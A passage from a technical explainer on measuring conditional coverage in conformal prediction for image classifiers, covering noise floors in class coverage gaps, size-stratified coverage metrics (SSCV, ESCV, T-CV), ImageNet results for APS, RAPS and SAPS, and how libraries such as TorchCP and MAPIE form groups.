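If a class has ten calibration images and the target is 90%, its threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is the share of the class's images that score at or below this threshold. It falls below 80% exactly when all ten calibration images come from the 80% of the class with the lowest scores, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%.

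By the same reasoning, if the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, coverage follows the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution mentioned earlier, which here is Beta(10, 1). When scores are tied, this distribution is a lower bound on coverage, as the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows. The mean is 10/11, or 90.9%, so the guarantee of at least 90% holds. But as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the lower tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set leads to low coverage. Among 1,000 classes with ten calibration images each, about 107 would have a true coverage below 80%.

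A small calibration set can move a predictor's actual coverage away from the target, and the error lasts until someone recalibrates the predictor. More test images will measure that error more accurately but won't remove it. A small test set affects only the measurement, so it can show a gap even when the actual coverage is fine.

The Beta distribution explains a regularity in the results of Ding and colleagues. With an average of ten calibration images per class, classwise calibration had a CovGap of 7.5 to 7.7 points on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Places365 with every score they used, even though the images, networks and accuracies differed. In a random draw that averages ten images per class, about a third of classes get eight or fewer. Their thresholds are infinite, so their coverage is 100%, which is 10 points above target. The other classes are 6 to 7 points off target on average, which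 brings the average over all classes to about 7.6 points.

Sampling a finite test set on top of a random calibration set gives a *beta-binomial* distribution: a binomial count whose underlying rate is itself random. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that measured coverage follows this distribution exactly for any size of test set, provided the data are exchangeable and scores have no ties. From the variance formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give, the variance of measured coverage is roughly

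α(1 − α) × (1/n + 1/m),

with n calibration and m test examples. The smaller sample therefore dominates. For a class with ten of each, the exact standard deviation is 12 points, and raising the number of test images from 10 to 1,000 only reduces it to 8.3. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) adds a warning for anyone who tries to estimate from experiments how often calibration goes badly wrong. A small test set widens the spread of the measurements, so the estimate is biased.

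*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) extends this to groups of inputs that share a threshold with all other inputs. Its bound shows that a group's measured coverage will be close to the target if the group's scores are distributed like the population's and both the calibration set and the group's test sample are large. CovGap is meant to detect mismatched score distributions, not gaps caused by small samples.

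A stricter guarantee can also protect against an unlucky calibration set. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) study models that replace engineering simulations, where some regions of an aircraft may have very few data points. They change the calibration step so that the guarantee describes the coverage of the one predictor the user has built, instead of an average over possible calibration sets. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) relates guarantees for a fixed calibration set, which go back to Vovk, to ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion. This kind of guarantee requires more data or larger prediction sets. To be 90% confident that a class has at least 90% coverage, the class needs at least 22 calibration images, because 0.9²²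 is the first power of 0.9 below 10%. If the class has fewer, its label has to go into every prediction set.

### How to tell a real gap from chance

The simplest precaution is to compute a confidence interval for each class. In the earlier example of four animals, 26 of 50 wolf photographs had "wolf" in their sets. The exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 37% to 66%, so wolves are clearly undercovered, though it's unclear by how much. For cats, with 276 of 300 covered, the interval is about 88% to 95%. It includes the target, so the 2 points that cats add to CovGap may be entirely noise. These intervals treat the threshold as fixed, so they don't account for random variation in the calibration sample.

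With many classes, some intervals will exclude the target by chance. With 25 images per class, a one-sided 5% test flags any class with six or more misses, and about 33 of 1,000 classes whose true coverage equals the target will have that many. The Bonferroni correction, which Angelopoulos and Bates explain for a related problem, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A class then needs at least 11 misses out of 25, a measured coverage of 56% or less, to be flagged. This almost rules out false alarms but also misses most real failures, since a class with a true coverage of 70% would be flagged only about 10% of the time. With 250 images per class, the cut-off rises to 81.6%, and the same class would almost certainly be flagged. A milder correction limits the share of false alarms among the flagged classes, which is usually more sensible if someone will look at each flagged class anyway.

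The best check for CovGap is to simulate the value that sampling noise alone would produce. Each simulation draws the number of covered images in each class from a binomial distribution with that class's actual number of test images and a rate of 90%, then computes CovGap from the simulated coverages. The measured value can then be compared with the results of a thousand simulations. For classwise calibration, each simulation first draws each class's rate from its Beta distribution instead of using 90%. The results show how much of the gap would remain with classwise thresholds and no other problem.

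Simply subtracting the floor overcorrects. If a measured gap is 5.0 points with 50 test images per class, subtracting the floor of 3.3 leaves 1.7. Under the bell-curve approximation, where squares add, the true gap is about 3.7. An exact correction exists if distances are squared instead of taken as absolute values. For a class with m test images, the quantity

(ĉ − 0.9)² − ĉ(1 − ĉ)/(m − 1)

has an expected value equal to the true squared distance, for any m of at least two. Its average over classes therefore has no noise floor, although single classes can come out negative. No such exact correction exists for absolute distances. The expected value of any statistic of a binomial count is a polynomial in the true coverage, and an absolute value, with its sharp corner at the target, is not one. Braun and colleagues take another route and train a model to predict which inputs are covered, then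 score it on inputs it has not seen. Overfitting then lowers the estimated gap instead of raising it.

Researchers often repeat an experiment over several random splits into calibration and test images and report the average. This reduces the influence of any one split but doesn't lower the noise floor, because every split's CovGap has the same upward bias. Ding and colleagues report standard errors of at most 0.2 points for CovGap over ten splits, which measure the precision of the average CovGap but not how much of it is noise. Averaging each class's coverage over the splits before taking distances does lower the floor. But it also averages out the variation from the calibration draw, so classwise calibration with ten images per class would look nearly perfect even though each individual predictor fails about a tenth of its classes. Splits also reuse the same images. *Empirically Validating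 Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that repeated splits can imitate an unlimited test set on ImageNet, where every class has plenty of images. They can't on PlantNet-300k, a long-tailed collection of plant photographs, where classwise calibration still left coverage violations, partly because each class had tiny calibration and test sets.

No statistical method will recover the coverage of a class with too few images. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon found that 69% of the classes in the same plant collection, and 90% of those in the 2018 version of iNaturalist, have fewer than 10 test examples. They built reduced versions of both datasets with 100 test examples in every remaining class, and weighted the classes by their frequency in the training data to estimate marginal coverage. Macro-coverage was similar on the full and reduced versions,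 as expected, because it averages class coverages without taking absolute values and so has no upward bias. They needed the reduced versions to plot individual classes.

Evaluators can merge rare classes instead of dropping them. Ding and colleagues did both in their 2023 iNaturalist experiments, using families of species as classes and removing families with fewer than 250 examples. Merging can hide poor coverage of one species behind good coverage of its relatives, and removal discards the classes most likely to be undercovered. About 150 test images per class are enough to bring the CovGap floor below 2 points, but getting it below 1 point takes nearly 600. Classwise thresholds also need separate images for calibration. Giving each of 1,000 classes the 1,000 calibration examples that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for a single threshold would take a million labelled images.

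## What is size-stratified coverage, and why does it test coverage input by input?

Checking coverage class by class splits an ImageNet test set into 1,000 small groups, which is why CovGap has such a high noise floor. Size-stratified coverage (SSC) splits the same images into perhaps five or six groups by the number of labels in their prediction sets, and computes coverage in each. Most of these groups are large enough to measure well. SSC also tests whether coverage differs between easy and hard inputs rather than between classes.

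### Small sets for easy inputs, large sets for hard ones

In the paper that introduced RAPS, Angelopoulos and colleagues want prediction sets to reach the coverage target, be small, and be *adaptive*, meaning smaller for easy inputs than for hard ones. A predictor that always returns the five most likely labels could reach the target, but its sets would not show which images are difficult. Smallness and adaptiveness often conflict, because hard images need large sets.

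The conformal guarantee doesn't require adaptiveness, so adaptiveness has to be checked separately. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest starting with a histogram of set sizes. A wide spread is usually a good sign, but a predictor with random set sizes would have one too. Adaptiveness also requires that the large sets go to the hard images.

The RAPS paper checks this by grouping ImageNet photographs by how highly the image classifier ResNet-152 ranks the true label. APS sets averaged 5 labels when the true label ranked first and 97 when it ranked below 100th. Softmax-score sets averaged 1.5 labels when the true label ranked first and between 2.4 and 3.0 in every harder group, so they grew much less with difficulty than APS sets did.

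But this doesn't tell us whether the sets grow by the right amount. A natural standard is input-conditional coverage, which requires the set at each input to be just large enough to contain the true label 90% of the time. We can't measure this for a single photograph, so Angelopoulos and colleagues looked for a consequence of it that they could check on a test set.

### Why coverage at every input implies coverage at every size

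Their Proposition 3 is as follows. Suppose P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) = 1 − α at every input x. Then for any collection A of set sizes that occurs with positive probability,

P(Y ∈ C(X) | |C(X)| ∈ A) = 1 − α,

where |C(X)| is the number of labels in the set. If coverage is 90% at every input, it is also 90% among inputs with one label, among inputs with 11 to 100 labels, and among inputs with any other range of sizes.

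The proof averages over inputs. Let c(x) be the coverage at input x, and let 1{|C(X)| ∈ A} equal 1 for inputs in the size group and 0 for all others. The coverage of the group is the average of c(x) over its members:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | |C(X)| ∈ A) = E[c(X) × 1{|C(X)| ∈ A}] / P(|C(X)| ∈ A).

If c(x) equals 1 − α for every x, it factors out of the average as a constant. The rest of the numerator is the probability of being in the group, which cancels the denominator and leaves 1 − α.

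The proof requires set size to depend only on the input x, so that averaging over the possible true labels at x can't move x into another size group. Randomised scores such as APS break this slightly, because the size then also depends on a random number. The original formula in the RAPS paper writes the prediction set as a function of both the input and the true label, which would invalidate the proof if taken literally. Later papers, such as *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, write it as a function of x alone.

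When groups depend on the true label, coverage can differ between them even if it is the same at every input. Suppose the true label at every input is the network's first choice with probability 0.6, its second with probability 0.3 and its third with probability 0.1, and every prediction set contains only the first two choices. Coverage is exactly 90% at every input, but it is zero among the inputs whose true label is the third choice. Grouping by the rank of the true label will therefore show coverage falling with difficulty even for a predictor with perfect input-conditional coverage. For APS on ResNet-152, coverage falls from 95% for images whose true label ranked first to 23% for those whose true label ranked below 100th. When the same images are grouped by set size, coverage rises from 88% for the smallest sets to 97% for the largest.

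Class coverage groups examples by their true label, so a classifier with perfect input-conditional coverage can still have a large class coverage gap. Coverage can also vary widely across inputs when the class coverage gap is zero. In the earlier example with ten labels, easy inputs get one label and 98% coverage, and hard inputs get three labels and 58% coverage. If every class has the same mix of easy and hard inputs, every class has 90% coverage and the true CovGap is zero. Size-stratified coverage shows the problem because it measures coverage separately for one-label and three-label sets.

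Proposition 3 can be used to disprove input-by-input coverage, but not to prove it. A group's coverage is the average of c(x) over its members, so if the 7-to-10-label group has a true coverage of 71%, some inputs in it must have coverage of 71% or lower. But a group at exactly 90% may contain inputs above and below the target.

The same proof works for any grouping that depends only on the input, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a photograph. Angelopoulos and Bates call the version with chosen features *feature-stratified coverage*. It requires someone to decide in advance which features matter, whereas any conformal classifier provides set size. Users can also see the set size before anyone knows the true label. A doctor who receives a list of five diagnoses would want to know how often lists of that length contain the right one.

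Where a photograph determines its label, coverage without randomisation is 0 or 1, so the premise of the proposition never holds. Exactly 90% coverage at every such photograph requires randomisation, and the smallest sets that achieve it contain only the correct label 90% of the time and are empty the other 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that input-conditional coverage is the wrong goal for a problem like ImageNet. They propose aiming instead for the conclusion of the proposition, which is at least 90% coverage for sets of every size. A practical classifier can come close to this, unlike coverage at every photograph, but it is a weaker requirement because it doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular kind of photograph.

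### Two scores from one set of groups

Angelopoulos and colleagues summarise the groups by the one furthest from the target. They call this the *size-stratified coverage violation*, or SSCV:

SSCV = max_j |ĉ_j − (1 − α)|,

where ĉ_j is the share of test inputs in size group j whose prediction sets contain the true label. The groups must not overlap, and together they must include every possible size. A perfect score is 0. Papers usually report SSCV as a fraction, so 0.07 means that the worst group is 7 percentage points from the target.

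In their tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates use the lowest coverage of any group instead:

SSC = min_j ĉ_j.

For the minimum group coverage, a perfect score is 0.9 for a 90% target, and lower is worse. If marginal coverage is exactly on target, the same predictors are perfect under both versions. Marginal coverage is the average of the group coverages, weighted by the number of inputs in each, so if no group is below 90%, none can be above it. The two versions can still differ on how bad an imperfect predictor is, because SSCV includes overcoverage and the minimum does not.

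### One network with five strengths of penalty

In the RAPS paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues ran RAPS on 20,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-152, k_reg = 5 and a 90% target, and varied the penalty λ. With λ = 0, RAPS is the same as APS. The table gives the coverage of each size group, with the number of images in brackets. The last two rows are calculated from the group coverages.

| Labels in the set | λ = 0 (APS) | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
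|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 88% (11,627) | 88% (11,539) | 89% (11,225) | 92% (10,476) | 93% (10,027) |
| 2 to 3 | 91% (3,687) | 91% (3,702) | 92% (3,741) | 93% (3,845) | 94% (3,922) |
| 4 to 6 | 91% (1,239) | 91% (1,290) | 92% (1,706) | 89% (4,221) | 83% (6,051) |
| 7 to 10 | 93% (688) | 93% (765) | 91% (1,314) | 71% (1,436) | no images |
| 11 to 100 | 94% (2,207) | 93% (2,604) | 86% (2,014) | 59% (22) | no images |
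| 101 to 1,000 | 97% (552) | 90% (100) | no images | no images | no images |
| SSCV | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Lowest group coverage | 88% | 88% | 86% | 59% | 83% |

APS has an SSCV of 0.07 because its largest sets are too large. Sets of more than 100 labels contain the true label 97% of the time, which is more than five standard errors above the target for a group of 552 images. Sets of at most one label contain it only 88% of the time. If the network's probabilities were right, APS would cover every size group equally, so Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are far from right. In practice, APS includes hundreds of labels for images that need fewer, and its sets for images that look easy are slightly too small.

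With λ = 1 the score is also 0.07, but for the opposite reason. The penalty adds 1 to the conformal score of the sixth-ranked label, which excludes it, so no set has more than five labels. ResNet-152 ranks the true label sixth or lower for about 6% of ImageNet images, and the sets for those images all miss it. Most of these images fall in the group with four to six labels, where coverage drops to 83%. The threshold then has to rise to keep overall coverage at 90%, which gives the easier images slightly more labels than they need and coverage of 93% to 94%.

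So APS and λ = 1 have the same SSCV, although the large sets are wasteful for APS and unreliable for λ = 1. This difference matters a lot to a user who cares mostly about missed labels, and it shows up in the lowest group coverage, which is 88% for APS and 83% for λ = 1. To see which set sizes are affected, a reader needs the full row of group coverages, which takes up little more space in a paper than SSCV and the lowest group coverage.

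The worst score, 0.31, occurs at λ = 0.1 and comes from 22 of the 20,000 images, of which 13 (59%) are covered. The result is not just noise, because without those images SSCV would still be 0.19, from the 1,436 images whose sets have seven to ten labels. Under APS, 2,759 images had sets of more than ten labels. The penalty moves nearly all of them into smaller sets, many of which omit the true label.

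Very light penalties give the best scores. With λ = 0.001, the number of sets with more than 100 labels falls from 552 to 100 and their coverage falls to 90%, while the other groups barely change. But of the 81 photographs in the sample whose true label the network ranked below 100th, APS covered 23% and RAPS with λ = 0.001 covered none. Even an ideal predictor would do badly on this group, because it is defined by the true label, though someone looking for rare and confusing cases may still prefer APS.

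### How software forms the groups

SSCV depends heavily on the boundaries between size groups, which Proposition 3 doesn't specify. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, as an example, groups of one label, two labels, and more than two. The ImageNet table can't be regrouped in exactly this way, but merging its last four rows gives groups of 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 4 or more labels. With the original six groups, SSCV for λ = 0.1 is 0.31, more than four times worse than for λ = 1. After merging, it falls to about 0.06, slightly better than the 0.07 for λ = 1.

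Most papers use fixed ranges of set sizes. TorchCP, a conformal prediction library for PyTorch, has an SSCV function with default ranges of 0–1, 2–3, 4–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000, which users can change. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the same ranges for tuning on ImageNet. They suit 1,000 classes, but with only ten classes the last two ranges are always empty and every set of four or more labels goes into one group.

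At the other extreme, every set size can be its own group. In *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, Jang and Lee (2025) describe ESCV, a variant of SSCV that does this, and criticise both metrics for relying on groups that may contain very few examples.

MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, also uses one group per set size by default. On ImageNet that means 1,001 groups, including one for empty sets. If only one image gets a set of, say, 437 labels and that set misses the true label, the lowest group coverage is 0%, however well the predictor does on other images.

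MAPIE users can ask for a smaller number of groups. For classifiers, the code then divides the possible set sizes into nearly equal ranges. The documentation instead says that the function ranks the sets by size and then divides them into groups, which sounds like groups with equal numbers of images. With 1,000 classes and five groups, the first group is every set of 0 to 200 labels. For RAPS with λ = 0.1, that group would contain all 20,000 images and have 90% coverage. The other four groups would be empty, and the function skips empty groups when it takes the minimum. The predictor would therefore seem to have no problem, even though its SSCV is 0.31 under the paper's ranges.

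Ranking makes sense for numerical outcomes, where each prediction is an interval and hardly any two intervals have exactly the same width. MAPIE's regression function ranks intervals by width and splits them into three groups by default, and it carries a warning against using it on intervals of constant width. Ranking a classifier's prediction sets by size produces many ties. Of the 20,000 APS sets in the table, 11,627 have at most one label, so if we cut the ranking into five groups of 4,000, these sets would fill the first two groups and most of the third. Which image went into which group would depend on how the software broke the ties.

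The libraries also return different quantities. TorchCP returns SSCV, for which 0 is best, while MAPIE has one function that returns the coverage of every group and another that returns the lowest. For APS in the table, SSCV is 0.07 and the lowest group coverage is 0.88. MAPIE's *Metrics for Conformal Prediction* page also prints a formula that adds up the coverages of the groups, so five groups at 90% would give 4.5, but the functions don't do this. A reported value is therefore hard to interpret, or to compare with another paper's, unless the authors state the size ranges and which of the two scores they used.

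### Tuning the penalty by SSCV

SSCV is a single number, so it can also be used for tuning. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to choose λ for RAPS. They first set k_reg to the smallest fixed set size that reached the coverage target on a separate batch of tuning images. Then they tried six values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.002 and kept the one with the lowest SSCV on those images, using the five set-size ranges that TorchCP later adopted.

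On test images, the median SSCV for ResNet-152 over ten trials was 0.070 for APS and 0.041 for tuned RAPS. RAPS had the lower value on all nine networks tested, but the improvement varied. SSCV fell from 0.070 to 0.030 on ResNet-50 but only from 0.072 to 0.059 on ResNet-101. In a second set of runs that included the softmax score, SSCV for ResNet-152 was 0.156 for softmax, 0.067 for APS and 0.039 for RAPS. The high softmax value fits with how little its sets grow for hard images. Softmax also had the smallest average set of the three methods, at 1.8 labels.

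Tuning for even coverage makes prediction sets larger, because every value of λ on the list is tiny and light penalties leave many large sets. With k_reg = 5, RAPS sets on ResNet-152 averaged 7.2 labels at λ = 0.001 and 2.6 at λ = 0.2. Larger sets also mean more work for the user. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, point out that any set of two or more labels may need a person to step in. Karimi and Samavi (2024), in *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, object that RAPS produces larger sets when tuned for adaptiveness. They propose judging prediction sets by a measure that combines the coverage violation with the average size.

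λ must be tuned on data separate from both the calibration set and the test set, because the coverage guarantee requires a score that is fixed before calibration. If λ is also tuned on the calibration images, the score function depends on them but not on a new image, so the new image's score is no longer exchangeable with theirs. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same tuning images to choose both k_reg and λ, which does no harm because they compute the threshold from separate images.

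The test images have to be separate for a different reason. SSCV measured on a finite sample is partly noise, so choosing the lowest of six measured values favours a λ whose error happened to be low. Suppose all six had a true SSCV of 0.05 and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest measured value would then average about 0.037, even though no λ was better than the others. The actual bias is smaller because the errors are strongly correlated, since all six values of λ use the same images and produce similar sets. It disappears if the final figure comes from images that weren't used to choose λ, as in the comparison of RAPS with APS above.

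The tuning set must also be fairly large. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that about 1,000 images were enough for choosing k_reg, because the results depend little on its exact value. Tuning for SSCV takes more images, because the value of SSCV comes from a single group. Under APS, only about 28 of 1,000 images would have sets of more than 100 labels, and one extra miss among them would change that group's coverage by 3.6 points, more than the difference between the tuned and untuned scores for ResNet-152.

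## When does size-stratified coverage miss a failure or report a false one?

Even on an unlimited test set, SSCV can be misleading. It can be zero for a predictor that never covers one of its classes, and it can reach its maximum for a predictor with exactly 90% coverage at every input.

### Failures hidden by equal set sizes

Suppose 90% of inputs belong to class A and 10% to class B, and the predictor always returns {A}. This can happen if a conformal classifier's network has learned only how common the classes are, and so gives A a probability of 0.9 on every input. The softmax score is then 0.1 for every A and 0.9 for every B. If slightly more than 90% of the calibration examples are As, the threshold is 0.1 and no set includes B. Every set has one label, so there is only one size group, with 90% coverage and an SSCV of 0. But class B has 0% coverage, and CovGap is (10 + 90)/2 = 50 points.

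Whether that SSCV of 0 is misleading depends on the inputs. If they carry no information about the class, every input has 90% coverage. If they make it obvious whether the class is A or B, every A has 100% coverage and every B has none. SSCV is 0 either way, because the set sizes are the same in both cases.

When a predictor's sets all have the same size, size-stratified coverage puts every input in one group. Calibration puts overall coverage at about the 90% target, so that group is bound to be on target, as Braun and colleagues also found on simulated data. Jang and Lee note that a group containing most of the inputs will be close to the target for the same reason.

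An SSCV of 0 can be meaningless for a real network too. As a baseline, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a predictor that returns the network's top few labels for every image, choosing at random between two neighbouring set sizes so that coverage is exactly 90%. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet the average size was 2.64, so every image got two or three labels. The usual SSCV ranges put sizes 2 and 3 in the same group, so this predictor has an SSCV of 0 apart from noise. That is better than the 0.039 of RAPS after tuning for SSCV, although the baseline's set sizes don't depend on how hard the image is. The same thing happens with seven of the other eight networks they tested. A histogram of set sizes would reveal the problem.

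Small groups can also hide a coverage failure. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) tested prediction intervals on five datasets, dividing the test points into eight groups. No method showed a statistically significant failure on the two smallest datasets. But their smallest groups had only 1 and 11 test points, so the tests would probably have missed a shortfall as large as those on the bigger datasets. The paper warns against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence that coverage holds in each group.

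### A failure that CovGap misses

Now suppose two classes are equally common and a network is overconfident on half of the inputs. On that half, it gives one label a probability of 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time. On the other half, it gives each label 0.5. The softmax score of the true label is 0.05 for 40% of all inputs, 0.5 for 50% and 0.95 for 10%, so the 90% quantile is 0.5. With that threshold, prediction sets on the overconfident half contain one label and have 80% coverage, while those on the other half contain both labels and have 100% coverage.

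If the network's mistakes fall equally on the two classes, each class has 90% coverage and CovGap is 0. SSCV is 0.10, because both size groups are 10 points off target. SSCV is more useful here because people are likely to trust a single label more than a pair, and a single label is wrong one time in five.

So CovGap can be low when SSCV is high, and the example with {A} shows that the reverse can also happen. It makes sense to report at least these two metrics. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* also reports worst-slab coverage, the lowest coverage in any slice of the input space above a minimum size.

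### False alarms from randomised sets

SSCV is based on the proposition that 90% coverage at every input implies 90% coverage at every set size. This can fail for predictors that randomise, including the ideal predictor that Romano and colleagues use as their model for APS.

The ideal predictor uses the true label probabilities and adds labels, from most to least likely, until their total probability reaches the target coverage. The total usually exceeds the target, so the predictor then drops the last label with a probability equal to the excess divided by that label's probability, which makes coverage exact. For example, if the target is 50% and the top label has a probability of 0.6, the predictor returns an empty set with probability (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6, or one time in six.

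If the photograph determines the label, the top label has probability 1. With a 90% target, the overshoot is 0.1, so the predictor returns the right label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Coverage is 90% for every photograph, but it is 100% among one-label sets and 0% among empty ones. If each size is its own group, SSCV is therefore 0.9, the highest possible value at this target.

An empty set never contains the true label, so a separate group for empty sets gives an SSCV of 0.9 to every predictor that returns even one. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by putting sizes 0 and 1 in the same group. For the ideal predictor, that group contains every photograph and has 90% coverage, so SSCV falls from 0.9 to 0. MAPIE gives empty sets their own group by default, so its lowest group coverage for the ideal predictor would be 0%.

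Merging the two sizes hides whether a miss was an empty set or a wrong label. Consider a predictor that returns one label for every photograph and is wrong on a tenth of them. Its merged group also has 90% coverage, and its SSCV is also 0, but coverage is zero at each photograph in that tenth. The difference between the two predictors matters a lot to a user, because an empty set is an obvious failure and a wrong label is not. In the ImageNet results for APS, the group with at most one label had 88% coverage, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the misses were empty sets and how many were wrong labels.

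False alarms also occur without empty sets. Suppose we repair the two-class example above so that every input has exactly 90% coverage, with the smallest possible sets. The confident half of the inputs, where the top label is right 80% of the time, must get both labels 50% of the time, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The other half, where the top label is right 50% of the time, must get both labels 80% of the time, since 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Now 35% of all inputs get a single label, and 25% get a single label that is right, so coverage among one-label sets is 25/35, or 71%. The repair gives every input the correct coverage but raises SSCV from 0.10 to 0.19.

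Randomisation changes a set by at most one label, which matters much more for sets of one or two labels than for large ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider it of little practical importance, and if nine labels give 89% coverage and ten give 91%, choosing between them at random hardly matters. But most ImageNet photographs get sets of only one or two labels. Turning randomisation off removes this kind of false alarm but causes slight overcoverage.

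### Is coverage at every input the right target?

The ideal predictor looks strange because it identifies the correct label but omits it from the prediction set 10% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues object that, if photographs determine their labels, exact 90% coverage for every photograph requires a perfect classifier. Their weaker goal, at least 90% coverage at every set size, doesn't penalize higher coverage.

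Ding and colleagues prefer class-conditional coverage for a different reason. If a photograph completely determines its label, a 90% chance of covering that label is hard to interpret. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) raises a related difficulty. Because labels are discrete, the score at a given input can take only a few values. Without randomisation, there may therefore be no threshold that gives exactly 90% coverage at that input, even if the network's probabilities are exactly right.

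Romano and colleagues call it "undeniable" that input-conditional coverage would be preferable to marginal coverage. The best argument for it is that users want the coverage rate to hold for particular subpopulations, which is where Braun and colleagues start. They use coverage in a group of similar inputs to estimate coverage at the inputs themselves. If coverage changes smoothly from one input to the next, the estimate converges to the true value as the groups shrink and the test set grows.

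Coverage in a group is still informative when each photograph determines its label. Suppose each photograph of a dark kitchen is either always covered or never covered, and 70% of them are covered. Someone who photographs dark kitchens will get a set without the right label 30% of the time, and won't know in advance which photographs will fail. The label is uncertain if we know only that the photograph shows a dark kitchen, even though the full image determines it.

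So the objections work against demanding exactly 90% coverage at each photograph and against treating 100% coverage as a failure, but not against demanding at least 90% in groups that users could recognise. They also don't apply when the input leaves the outcome open, as when a doctor predicts how a patient will respond to a drug. Both sides propose coverage within groups, and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses the same construction for bins of inputs and for classes, with a separate threshold for each part of the data. In practice, the two sides disagree about how to form the groups.

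### Grouping by set size, one size at a time

Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, object that SSCV depends on ranges of set sizes that a person has to choose, and that different ranges give inconsistent results. They replace SSCV with the *each-size coverage violation*, or ESCV, which makes every set size its own group:

ESCV = max_j max(0, 1 − α − ĉ_j),

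where ĉ_j is the coverage among sets with exactly j labels and j runs from 1 to the number of classes. ESCV counts only undercoverage and leaves out empty sets. It is therefore 0 for the ideal predictor, which avoids that false alarm. It is also 0 for the predictor that always returns {A}.

Huang and colleagues used ESCV to compare RAPS with their own score, SAPS (*sorted adaptive prediction sets*), which discards every probability except the largest and scores the other labels by their rank. On ImageNet, averaged over several networks, SSCV was 0.28 for RAPS and 0.23 for SAPS, while ESCV was 0.53 for RAPS and 0.40 for SAPS. With some networks RAPS had an ESCV of 0.9, which means that for at least one set size, every set missed the true label.

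A single image can cause an ESCV of 0.9 if no other image gets a set of the same size. Jang and Lee measured both metrics for APS on ResNet-18, a small image network, and got an SSCV of 0.046 and an ESCV of 0.900 from the same sets. ESCV removes the choice of size ranges, but this makes the groups smaller and the result noisier.

### Grouping by difficulty

Jang and Lee want groups of equal size, ordered by how hard the images are. The true label's rank in the network's list is a natural measure of difficulty, but many images share the same rank. A network with 80% accuracy ranks the true label first for 80% of images, so most of the groups would contain only images of rank one. Grouping by rank also depends on the true label, which can make coverage look uneven even for a perfect predictor.

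Their alternative is to see how much the network's output changes when they add a little random noise to the image. The *ease* of an image x is

E(x) = (1/L) × Σ_l sim(f(x), f(x + δ_l)),

where f(x) is the network's output, each δ_l is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, L is the number of draws, and sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between the two outputs. If noise hardly changes the output, the image counts as easy. They sort the test images by ease and cut the list into equal groups, in most experiments 50 groups of 400 images. On the four networks they plotted, the true label's average rank generally fell as ease rose, so ease is a reasonable stand-in for difficulty. Changing the brightness, contrast or saturation instead of adding noise made little difference.

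The first of their two metrics, T-CV, is SSCV computed on these ease groups. It is the largest absolute difference between any group's coverage and the target. Ease doesn't depend on the true label or on the random number used to build the set, so if coverage is 90% at every input, it is also 90% in every ease group. T-CV therefore gives no false alarm for the ideal predictor.

Jang and Lee compared the methods on ImageNet with nine networks, 20,000 test images and a 90% coverage target. The table shows their results averaged over the networks.

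| Method | Labels per set | SSCV | ESCV | T-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.304 |
| APS | 15.4 | 0.092 | 0.380 | 0.065 |
| RAPS | 2.6 | 0.027 | 0.405 | 0.155 |
| SAPS | 2.0 | 0.025 | 0.281 | 0.148 |

SAPS is narrowly the best of the four scores by SSCV, the softmax score by ESCV, and APS by T-CV. APS is the worst by SSCV.

Overcoverage at a 90% target can't exceed 0.10, so the softmax score's T-CV of 0.304 must come from undercoverage. On average, its worst group of 400 images had only about 60% coverage. APS does well on T-CV because it gives large sets to the images on which the network's output is unstable. Those large sets probably also cause its poor SSCV, because they cover the true label almost every time, which counts as a violation of nearly 0.10.

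The low SSCV of SAPS and RAPS is harder to trust, because Jang and Lee used SSCV to tune both methods. With ResNet-18, SAPS had an SSCV of 0.002 and a T-CV of 0.255, so at least one group of images had coverage of about 65%. Its sets averaged five labels, and we would expect an SSCV that close to zero if nearly all of them fell into the single range from 4 to 10 labels. Tuning for SSCV seems to have favored sets of nearly constant size, for which SSCV can't detect uneven coverage between groups of images.

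SSCV and T-CV differed most at an 80% target, for the softmax score on ViT-H-14, a large network with 88.5% accuracy. SSCV was 0.001 and T-CV was 0.790. Because the network is right more often than the target requires, the softmax score can meet the target by returning one label for most images and none for the hard ones. The sets averaged 0.85 labels, so at least 15% were empty. Nearly all the sets fell into the merged group of sizes 0 and 1, whose coverage was on target, but in the worst of the 50 ease groups only about 1% of the sets contained the true label.

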